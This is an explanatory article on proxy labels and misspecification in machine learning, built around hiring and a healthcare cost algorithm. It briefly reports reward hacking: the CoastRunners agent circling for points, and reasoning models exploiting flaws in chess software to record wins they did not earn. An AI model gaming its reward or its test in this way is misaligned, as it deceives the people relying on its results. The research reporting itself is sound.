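# Proxy objectives in machine learning, and why "should have been hired" cannot be measured

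## What a model is trained to do and what its designers want

A proxy objective is a quantity that a computer can calculate and that engineers optimise in place of their actual goal. Machine learning needs proxies because a learning algorithm improves a model by comparing its outputs with recorded numbers, and few of the goals people care about are recorded as numbers. Suppose, for example, that an employer gets more applications than its recruiters can read carefully and wants a model that picks good hires. It has several years of past applications, with records of whether the company hired each applicant and, for those who joined, their later performance ratings. By the time a team of data scientists has turned these records into a working system, the employer's question has changed more than once, possibly without anyone noticing.

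### From the goal to a label

The designers of a hiring model start with a loose goal, such as a better workforce, fewer people who leave within months, or perhaps a fairer process than the old one. They narrow it to a question about each applicant, such as whether this person should have been hired. The true answer is the target, meaning what the designers want to know, and is written Y*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Formal work on hiring tends to start here. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) models each applicant as having a single unobserved characteristic, being qualified or not, and counts the hiring algorithm as successful when it hires a qualified person or turns down an unqualified one. This assumes that the question has one true answer for each applicant, which is open to doubt because what makes a good hire is partly a question of values.

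No column in the employer's file holds Y*, so the team uses an existing column, such as the past hiring decision, as the proxy label, Y. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company whose engineers want to predict "employee quality" and use existing performance reviews to stand in for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives another option, which is to count an employee as good if he or she is rarely late. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), developers of hiring tests that measure cognitive traits often ask the employer to identify current staff whom it considers good, and membership of that group becomes the label. These are all different Ys for what the employer would describe as the same Y*. Confusingly, many textbooks call the column that holds Y the "target variable".

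Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a label from the available data. In measurement theory, an analyst defines the concept first and then collects data to fit it, but the interviewees mostly started from the data they already had. They weighed validity (whether the label captures the concept) against four other criteria: simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. If a candidate label failed on one of these, they sometimes replaced it, combined several outcomes into one, or gave up the project. The sample is small and doesn't cover recruitment, but the employer's team faces the same constraint, since it can only use what someone has already recorded.

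### The loss, and what minimises it

With a label in hand, the team needs a number for how badly a model does on it. A loss function takes the model's output for an applicant, together with that applicant's label, and returns a penalty. Call the application x, the model's output f(x) and the penalty ℓ(f(x), y). Over a file of n applications the average loss is

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

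and training is a search for settings of the model that make L(f) small. A common choice of penalty is the squared error, (f(x) − y)².

Take three past applicants whose forms agree in every field the model reads: the same degree, four years of experience, the same test score. Recruiters hired two of them (Y = 1) and rejected the third (Y = 0). Because the inputs are identical, the model has to give all three the same output, p, and the average loss is

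[(p − 1)² + (p − 1)² + (p − 0)²] / 3 = (p − 2/3)² + 2/9

An output of 0 gives a loss of 0.67, an output of 1 gives 0.33 and an output of 0.5 gives 0.25. The loss is lowest at p = 2/3, the average of the three labels, where it is 2/9, or about 0.22. This loss remains because recruiters treated identical forms differently, and no model that reads only these fields can remove it.

Now suppose somebody knew that both people hired were mistakes and that the rejected applicant should have been hired. Y* would be 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/3. The calculation doesn't use these values, so the minimum stays at 2/3 whatever they are.

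The result does not depend on the size of the file. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, gives the name risk to the expected loss over a whole population, and finds the predictor with the lowest risk by treating each x separately. This works because, with no restriction on the model, its output for one kind of application does not constrain its output for another. For squared error the expected loss at a given x splits into two terms:

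E[(f(x) − Y)² | x] = (f(x) − E[Y | x])² + Var(Y | x)

The model affects only the squared term, which is zero when f(x) equals E[Y | x], the average label among applicants with that application. If the labels are 0 and 1, this average is the probability that the label is 1. With a different loss, the best output would be a different summary of Y, such as the more common label at that x if the team counts mistakes. At best, therefore, a model trained on past hiring decisions accurately predicts what the company's former recruiters would have decided. Some employers might want that for consistency, but it is not what this employer asked for.

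### From the output to a decision

The employer turns a forecast into a hiring decision with a rule, usually a threshold on the model's output. The textbook derives the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. If a bad hire costs a, a missed good one costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing, the rule with the lowest expected cost accepts an applicant when p is at least a/(a + b). With equal costs, the threshold is 1/2 and the employer accepts all three applicants discussed above. An employer who thinks a bad hire is three times as costly as a missed good one uses a threshold of 3/4 and rejects all three.

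The formula is sound only when the probability and the costs concern the same event, and here they do not. The employer's costs depend on Y*, because a bad hire is someone who turns out badly, whereas the probability p is about Y, an earlier recruiter's decision. Combining the two is an easy mistake, and it treats a forecast of past decisions as a judgment of merit.

A model's effect on outcomes also depends on how people use its output. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) treat prediction, decision and outcome as separate steps, and point out that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve outcomes even when their predictions are accurate. In one large pilot study they discuss, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but they largely ignored it.

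### Falling short of the objective, and having the wrong one

When the finished system disappoints, the cause may be that the model falls short of its stated objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the standard division of this shortfall into three errors:

- Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen size and form cannot match the ideal predictor exactly.
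- Estimation error arises because the team has a finite file and not the whole population of applicants, and the model that fits the file best is not quite the one that fits the population best.
- Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops before it reaches the best fit available.

Maier and colleagues say that in practice all three are above zero, so a trained model almost surely does not fully satisfy its objective.

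The cause may also be misspecification, where the stated objective differs from the goal, so a model can do everything its objective requires and still fail the employer. Researchers in AI alignment sometimes call this outer misalignment, and call a model's failure to meet its stated objective inner misalignment. Hardt and Recht's textbook gives a hiring example that isolates misspecification by assuming no prediction error. A company has a perfect estimate of the hours each applicant will work over the next five years, takes hours as a reasonable measure of productivity, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The rule systematically disadvantages applicants who are more likely to take parental leave, which the company itself offers and considers irrelevant to whether someone deserves the job.

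The usual remedies in machine learning act on the shortfall. A larger model reduces approximation error, more data reduces estimation error, and longer or better training reduces optimisation error. To see what they leave alone, compare the model's output with the average of the target:

f(x) − E[Y* | x] = (f(x) − E[Y | x]) + (E[Y | x] − E[Y* | x])

The first bracket is the shortfall, and it shrinks as the model and the file grow. The second does not contain f. It depends on how recruiters or managers produced the labels, so ten times as many applications handled by the same people in the same way would not change it. New data can reduce it only if the labels are closer to Y*. In the example of the three applicants, the second bracket is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A half-trained model that outputs 0.5 is closer to the target average of 1/3 than a fully trained one that outputs 2/3, so further training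 lowers the loss but makes the model worse at what the employer wanted.

That may not be typical. Teams choose proxies because they expect them to correlate with the target, and where the second bracket, the gap between proxy and target, is small, reducing the first is well worthwhile. But a team cannot tell from the loss whether that gap is small. This is also a problem for choosing labels by how predictable they are, a criterion that Guerdan and colleagues found in use. A team that replaces one label with another because models predict the new one better will see its reported error fall, but it may also have widened the gap between proxy and target, which goes unreported.

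The two failures are less distinct than the equation suggests. Maier and colleagues argue that a finite sample alters the objective itself, and can count as a second source of misspecification. Their example is an image model that learns to associate insects with foliage, because its training pictures showed them there, and fails on an insect against an unusual background. A broader set of pictures would help with this problem, but in misspecification in the strict sense, the label would still be wrong even if the data covered every case.

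### Where the idea comes from

This problem did not begin with computers. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour but want another. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publication.

In July of the same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on monetary policy at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies it as the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". Central banks had begun using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the chosen measures. Goodhart concluded that a pattern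 found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something. In his own encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

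The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached much the same view from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His evidence included a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the term "Goodhart's law" has since been used so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous.

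Both laws describe what happens to a measure under pressure, and formal work has since studied when the damage is mild and when it is severe. Misspecification exists before anyone applies pressure. The past decisions in the employer's file may already have been a poor guide to Y* when recruiters made them, before there was a model for applicants to game.

AI safety researchers call this reward misspecification. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results over others, and the reward engineers specify may measure something other than what they want. Maier and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, for the point that a specified objective is usually only a proxy for what its developer intends. In the standard example, a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect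 checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

### Tasks where the answer can be checked

This problem mostly doesn't arise in board games. The rules of chess define a win, so the result of a finished game is the target itself. Y equals Y*, and the second bracket in the equation above is zero. A program can play millions of games against itself and get a correct label from every one. More data and larger models then bring it closer to the goal.

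An outcome can be hard to predict and still be measurable. Hardt and Recht's textbook opens its account of prediction with the problem of telling the sex of an abalone, a marine snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule guesses male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more, and it is often wrong because rings carry little information about sex. But each snail's sex is recorded, so a researcher can count the errors and test whether another input works better.

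Even in chess, someone has to make sure that the recorded result matches the real one. Maier and colleagues report an experiment in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a strong chess engine, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win that they could not get by legal play. The label recorded a win even though the model had not achieved the target, a legal win. Anyone who doubts a chess result can check the moves against the rules, but an employer who doubts a label in the hiring file has no similar check, because no set of rules determines who should have been hired.

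## Why "should have been hired" cannot be measured

Four obstacles prevent an employer from measuring whether an applicant should have been hired. The employer's goal has several parts, with no agreed weights. Nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done. The answer for one applicant depends on the other applicants and on the vacancy. Finally, "should" covers judgments of fairness and purpose, which an employer cannot settle by recording outcomes. Better data would reduce only some of these obstacles.

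### A goal with several parts

People roughly agree on which messages are spam. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* contrasts this with the "good" employee, a category that somebody at the company has to define. Suppose the employer cares about output, retention (how long the person stays) and help to colleagues, and knows in advance exactly how two applicants would score out of 10 on each.

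| Applicant | Output | Retention | Help to colleagues | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.33 | 7.35 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.67 | 6.30 |

Equal weights favour B, but an employer that puts 0.7 on output and 0.15 each on retention and help prefers A. If retention and help split the remaining weight equally, A ranks above B once the weight on output exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54. The employer in this example already knows everything about both people's future work, so it has no more facts to collect.

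The weighted sum depends on other choices too, such as what length of stay earns an 8. Adding the scores is also a choice, because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. An employer that disqualifies anyone with a retention score below 4 would reject A whatever the weights.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An applicant C who would score 5, 2 and 3 is worse than both A and B on every count, so C ranks below them under any positive weights. Two managers with different priorities could agree to reject C, but they would still disagree about A and B.

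*FairTargetSim* lets users see how the weights affect who gets selected. The user creates two sets of weights by moving sliders for the importance of five cognitive traits, such as memory and attention. For each set, the software applies the weights to real people's test results, labels 100 of the top 15% as "good" employees, and trains a model on those labels. *FairTargetSim* reports that the two models often select groups with very different mixes of gender, age, education and nationality. But the sliders weight only test scores, not anything that happened at work, so an employer cannot use the simulator to find out how much its own choice of weights would matter.

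Data can help set weights if the parts serve a larger goal. An employer interested only in profit could estimate what it costs to replace someone who leaves, and weight retention accordingly. But Fagan (2025) writes in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that employers seldom do this, and that even one that says it maximises profit does not necessarily calculate what each hire adds. Public bodies can be just as vague. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers which found that priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help.

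### Outcomes that never happened

To say that an employer should have hired someone is to compare two outcomes for the employer: V₁ if it hires the applicant, and V₀ if it does not. The employer sees V₁ for the people it hires and V₀ for the people it rejects, but never both for the same person. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes the best-known part of this problem, that nobody observes a rejected applicant's job performance. The problem also affects hired people, because a satisfactory employee may still have been the wrong choice if the job would otherwise have gone to someone better.

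Outside researchers face the same gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an audit of hiring models from the vendor pymetrics, acknowledges that it could not measure applicant quality, so it could not determine whether the people the models systematically rejected would have done the jobs well. Many employers don't use even the outcomes they could observe. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2023) cites an estimate that only about a third of US companies monitor whether their hiring practices lead to good employees.

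Better data can help a lot, if an organisation will pay to collect it. During the Second World War the US Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reports that everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed to complete the course, against 23.9% of those in the highest. Because low scorers had also entered training, the psychologists could see how applicants whom the tests would normally exclude actually did.

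Admissions sometimes provide similar evidence by accident. Bhargava and Assadi describe a study that compared 24 applicants whom Yale's medical school accepted but who went elsewhere with 27 whom Yale rejected after an interview and who attended the same schools. The researchers found no significant relationship between Yale's decisions and later performance, but with groups this small, they would probably have detected only a large difference. Even a large trial of this kind shows only how rejected applicants do on average, which statistical methods can sometimes estimate without a trial. Neither approach can show how a particular person would have done.

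### The other applicants and the vacancy

With one vacancy and equal weights, the employer should hire B and turn A down. If B had never applied, A might have been the right choice. A's application and future work are the same in both cases, so Y* cannot depend on A alone.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* avoids this problem by treating being qualified as a fixed trait that a person either has or lacks. But if twenty qualified people apply for one post, even the best possible algorithm has to reject nineteen of them, and by that standard each rejection is an error. Being qualified may be a real trait, but it is a different target from "should have been hired".

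Whether someone should have been hired also depends on the vacancy. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), points out that using a given predictor to select people may improve results in one part of an organisation and harm another. A competitive salesperson might do well in a team whose members work alone but damage one whose members share customers.

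An employer can record who else applied, how many posts were open and which team each person joined. It could then train a model to rank the applicants within each pool, which would account for simple competition for a post. The effects that colleagues have on one another are harder to measure, because five people can be chosen from a hundred applicants in 75,287,520 ways and the employer observes the results of only one.

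### What "should" adds

Suppose all this were settled, and two applicants for one post had identical forecasts on every part of the goal. One learned the work through a relative at the company, and the other learned it without help. Some people would prefer the second applicant because she had fewer chances, while others would toss a coin. Their future performance is the same, so no record of it can show which view is right.

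In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that a person's "quality" is "essentially contested", a term from philosophy for concepts that people understand in several ways, which may conflict. They distinguish disputes about how to measure one agreed understanding, which evidence can help resolve, from disputes about which understanding to adopt, which are about values. In their view, disputes about values are often mistaken for disputes about measurement because the participants argue over formulas, and this makes the choice of understanding harder to follow for the people it affects.

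Bhargava and Assadi give a different reason why forecasts do not settle who should get a job. They argue that being able to choose one's colleagues is valuable in itself, so algorithms should not entirely replace interviews, however well they predict performance. But they also cite a study of elite professional firms, which often looked for candidates whose leisure interests and experiences were similar to those of their staff. Employees' freedom to choose their colleagues may therefore be what excludes an outsider, and weighing that freedom against the exclusion is again a question of values.

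Data can inform such a judgment, for instance by showing who loses under each policy, but someone with the authority to decide still has to make it.

### What the usual labels contain

The table sets out the main faults of the five usual proxy labels.

| Proxy label | What it wrongly includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decision | Recruiters' habits and prejudices; the strength of that month's other applicants | Everything that happened after the decision |
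| Supervisor rating | The supervisor's leniency and general impression of the person | Work that the supervisor does not see |
| Tenure | A lack of other job offers; redundancies | The quality of the work; the merits of people who leave for better jobs |
| Sales | Territory, season and the quality of customer leads | Help to colleagues; customers who later cancel |
| Promotion | Openings higher up; favouritism | Good work in jobs with no next step, or by people who do not want one |

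A team that wants a label for every applicant has to use the past hiring decision, because the other four labels exist only for people who got the job. But the hiring decision contains no information about the work.

Recruiting platforms also have labels such as whether a candidate clicked on an advertisement or applied. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on recruitment AI and concludes that labels based on behaviour mix up exposure, preference and qualification. Someone who never applied may have been unsuitable or uninterested, or may never have seen the advertisement.

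An accuracy figure does not help the team choose among these labels. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always relative to the chosen output variable. The team could combine several labels to dilute the faults peculiar to each, but it would then have to choose their weights.

### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists, who study people at work, met this difficulty long before machine learning. They check a selection test against a measure of job performance, which they call the criterion, and they call the difficulty of finding a good one the criterion problem. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) begins its history of the problem in 1917. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) quotes a 1983 book that still described it as one of the field's most vexing problems after more than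 sixty years.

The wartime pilot tests are the classic case. They predicted who would complete training, but the services wanted pilots who would be good in combat. Starting in 1944, a Navy team under Captain John Jenkins measured this by asking 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific each to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. According to the National Research Council, none of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations "to any marked degree". The report on the Navy study reached the same conclusion about an Army Air Force programme that compared test results with other measures of combat performance.

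The tests may still have been useful for finding combat pilots, despite this result. Sixty per cent of the men named received only one nomination, so the measure often rested on a single opinion. The tests and the training had also removed most of the weak candidates, and a useful test can look uninformative among those who remain. But the result does show that a test can predict a convenient criterion very well while its value for the real goal remains unknown. The psychologist Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that his colleagues had concentrated on criteria that were "predictable rather than appropriate". The data scientists whom Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed sixty years later faced the same temptation, and some of them replaced labels that were hard to predict.

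Outside the armed forces, the commonest criterion has been the supervisor's rating. The National Research Council lists four well-studied faults:

- halo, where a supervisor gives an employee similar marks on aspects of the job that are supposed to be separate
- leniency, where the marks are higher than the work deserves
- restriction of range, where everyone gets much the same mark
- unreliability, where the marks are erratic

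Psychologists tried to correct these errors by redesigning the forms. From 1963, for example, some forms described a specific behaviour at each point on the scale, so that all supervisors would understand a 3 the same way. The Council concluded that changing the format had no consistent effect on the errors.

Agreement between supervisors gives an idea of how much error remains. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 samples and finds a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* gives an older figure of about 0.52. If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors would disagree about how to rank a random pair of employees about 27% of the time at a correlation of 0.65 and 33% at 0.52, compared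 with 50% if they were guessing.

Supervisors and employees agree much less. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* reports a correlation of 0.22 between employees' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings across 115 samples. Employees may rate themselves too highly, but they also know about work that their supervisors never see.

More ratings would help with part of this. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at r, the standard formula for the reliability of their average is 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.65 to about 0.79. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one supervisor, but not those from a prejudice or blind spot that both share. Shared errors also raise r, which makes the ratings look more reliable.

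### Testing a measure without the true answer

Social scientists often have to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought this approach to machine learning because, they argue, computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing.

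They begin with reliability, which means that similar inputs should give similar results. One school system's measure of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong, so they also set out seven aspects of validity. Applied to a performance rating that stands in for "good employee", these are:

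- Face validity: do the scores look plausible to people who know the work?
- Content validity: does the rating cover everything that belongs to the concept, and nothing else? This includes asking whether the concept has a single agreed meaning.
- Convergent validity: does the rating correlate with other, established measures of the same thing?
- Discriminant validity: does it follow something it should not, such as how often the employee has lunch with the manager?
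- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that played no part in the rating, such as customer complaints?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support well-founded beliefs about the concept, for example that most people improve during their first months in a job?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people use the rating, and is that acceptable? Some teachers whose jobs depended on effectiveness scores began to "teach to the test".

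None of these tests compares the rating with Y*, because no one has values for Y*. They provide only indirect evidence, which is why Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. They also warn that a flawed measure can pass the convergent test if the measure it agrees with has the same flaw. When a concept is contested, they ask the designer to state which understanding of it the measure is meant to capture. An employer can do this, but evidence that a rating captures "productive and likely to stay" is not evidence that it captures another manager's idea of a good employee.

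### Where the gap enters

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe a similar gap in the model's inputs. They distinguish a construct space, which contains the features the employer would ideally base decisions on, from an observed space, which contains the features it can measure. Decisions form a third space. In their hiring example, knowledge of the job belongs to the construct space and years of experience to the observed space.

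Each space has a distance that measures how different two people are. If d is the true distance between applicants p and q, and d̂ is the distance between their records, the distortion is the largest value of |d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| over all pairs. Two applicants who know the job equally well are at distance zero in the construct space. But if one has three years' experience and the other eight, because only one of them could get work in the industry, their records are far apart.

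Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. They show that a designer can guarantee this only by assuming that the distortion is tiny, a worldview they call "what you see is what you get". A rival worldview, "we're all equal", assumes that groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so large differences between their records come from how society or the employer produced those records. The employer cannot tell from its file which assumption is right, because both are about the construct space, which the file does not contain. Outside evidence might help, such as a test in which people with different experience do the same work.

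Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, analyse the label. Their causal diagram links the recorded inputs, the information that only human decision-makers have, the decision, the target Y* and the proxy Y. From it they derive five sources of what they call target variable bias. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y* and Y, as when managers give higher ratings to people like themselves. The remaining sources arise because the decision affects the outcome, as it does in hiring:

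- Intervention effects: getting the job changes the person's prospects, for instance through training.
- Selective labels: performance records exist only for the people hired.
- Selection bias: past recruiters favoured some kinds of applicant, so the records contain too many of them.
- Confounding: recruiters acted on something missing from the file, such as an impression at interview, that also affects performance.

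They then divide the team's work into two models. A measurement model estimates the target, Y*, from recorded data, and a prediction model forecasts that estimate from the application. The team can test the prediction model on applications held out of training. It cannot learn or test the measurement model this way, because no past data contain Y*. Every team still has a measurement model, because using performance ratings, Y, as the label without further thought means assuming that Y* = Y.

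Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions relied on this assumption, and also on the assumptions that the people and the model had the same information and that decisions did not affect outcomes. These assumptions are harmless for some tasks, such as counting jellybeans in one of the experiments, because no decision changes the number of beans. But it is dangerous to apply the results to decisions such as hiring.

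The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that researchers devised for child-protection work, can help teams find their hidden assumptions. Teams imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then consider what worries remain. An employer with a perfect forecast of next year's performance ratings would still have to worry about lenient managers, unseen work and people who leave in the second year, which are not prediction problems.

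The framework is most useful for the problem of missing outcomes for rejected applicants, which it breaks into parts that a statistician can work on. It helps less with the other obstacles because its diagram represents Y* as a single variable, which requires the employer to have already decided what Y* is.

### Jobs with a narrow goal

One could object that some employers know exactly what they want. Fagan argues more generally that goals are often explicit and objective from the outset. Lenders want repayment, and a town awarding a building contract mostly wants a low price. Where employers have not stated their goals, he suggests that a court hearing a discrimination case could make them disclose those goals and the weight they give each one.

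Some hiring research supports the objection. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* found that candidates picked only by an algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and human screeners. They were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on the job. An employer with such results has good reason to prefer the algorithm to its screeners, but it still doesn't know how applicants who never reached an interview would have done.

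Telephone sales is a favourable case for measuring "should have been hired". Suppose a company cares only about first-year revenue, hires anyone likely to bring in more than they cost, and has no limit on vacancies. It doesn't have to weight different goals, because it has only one. Applicants also don't compete with each other, at least if they don't take each other's customers.

Revenue still needs some correction. If one salesperson brings in $120,000 in a territory where colleagues average $130,000, and another brings in $90,000 where the average is $70,000, the raw figures rank them in the wrong order. The company can adjust for territory or distribute customer leads at random, and it can subtract cancelled orders. To learn about the people it would normally reject, it can give some of them a trial, as the Army Air Force did. It would then have a good measure of who brings in enough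 revenue, and a model trained on that measure would target what the company wants. The objection is right on this point, and an employer that can honestly narrow its goal should probably do so.

Few jobs meet these conditions. Most sales teams also want repeat customers, honest dealing and help for new colleagues, so the company must again choose how much weight to give each. Even when a job does meet the conditions, the company has measured only who would bring in enough revenue, which is narrower than who should have been hired. If some customers buy less from people with foreign accents, the adjusted sales figures would correctly record the lost revenue, and a model trained on them would give applicants with foreign accents lower scores because of the customers' prejudice. The company cannot use the figures to decide whether it may pursue revenue on those terms. Fagan, who is more hopeful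 than most about measuring goals, says that judging whether a goal is reasonable "is a moral decision".

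## What a model learns from the wrong label

Label bias is a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target, often larger for one group than for another. A manager introduces it by marking down employees with foreign degrees, and a recruiter by favouring graduates of one university. A model that perfectly predicts biased labels reproduces their bias, and testing it on more labels of the same kind cannot reveal the problem.

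### How the bias reaches the predictions

Write B for the error in a label, so that Y = Y* + B. The best model's output, the average label at x, then splits into two parts:

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + E[B | x]

The damage depends on how B varies with x. If managers' errors are random and average zero for every kind of application, the last term is zero and the errors cancel out in a large enough file. If every manager adds half a point to every rating, every forecast is half a point too high, but the ranking of applicants stays the same. The ranking can change when the error depends on something in the application that the model takes as input.

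Suppose that employees with domestic and foreign degrees do equally good work and deserve an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, but managers rate those with foreign degrees 0.4 points too low. Applications name the university, so the model that best predicts these ratings forecasts an average of 3.5 for people with domestic degrees and 3.1 for people with foreign degrees. The team then tests the model on ratings held out of training. These come from the same managers and have the same averages, so the model looks accurate for both groups. Adding 0.4 to the forecasts for people with foreign degrees would correct the bias, but it would also raise that group's average squared error on the held-out ratings by 0.4², or 0.16. A team that keeps whichever model does best on those ratings would therefore reject the correction.

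Comparing accuracy between groups does catch a different failure. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. The devices performed poorly in Black patients, probably because developers had calibrated them mainly on White patients. Blood oxygen was the right target, so comparing the readings with true oxygen levels exposed the fault. According to the playbook, no basic check will reveal a wrong target, so somebody has to state what the algorithm should predict and test it against that. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, also treat mismeasured labels as a separate source of racial bias that is harder to detect than others.

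### Health costs and health needs

The best-documented case comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The health systems want to find the patients who most need care, but the algorithm predicts each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It bases this prediction on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race.

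The researchers obtained scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as White. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. For each score, the researchers looked up the patient's costs in the year the algorithm was predicting, and how ill the patient was that year according to diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

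The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

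Both findings hold because the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport and childcare, and to evidence that doctors treat Black patients differently and that Black patients trust the health system less. Because of this gap in cost, an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' needs.

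The researchers estimated how the disparity affected who got help by simulating a programme without it. They compared White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

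Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so they were already over-represented. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. No actual model achieved the 46.5% figure. The swaps behind it used illnesses recorded during the year, which a working model would have to predict in advance, and treated the number of chronic conditions as the measure of need.

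The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their labels, using two-thirds of the patients for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
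| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Anyone who judged the models on costs would have kept the first one. Training on chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share was still well below the simulated 46.5%.

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a 2019 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It said that the cost model was only one of many factors meant to guide patient selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The programme was meant to work that way, but doctors at this hospital corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rates within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due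 to chance. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

### What has happened since

Before the study came out, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then changed only the model's label, from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this improvement follows directly from the change, since both the new label and the test include health. But the result shows that the company already had enough data for a much better label.

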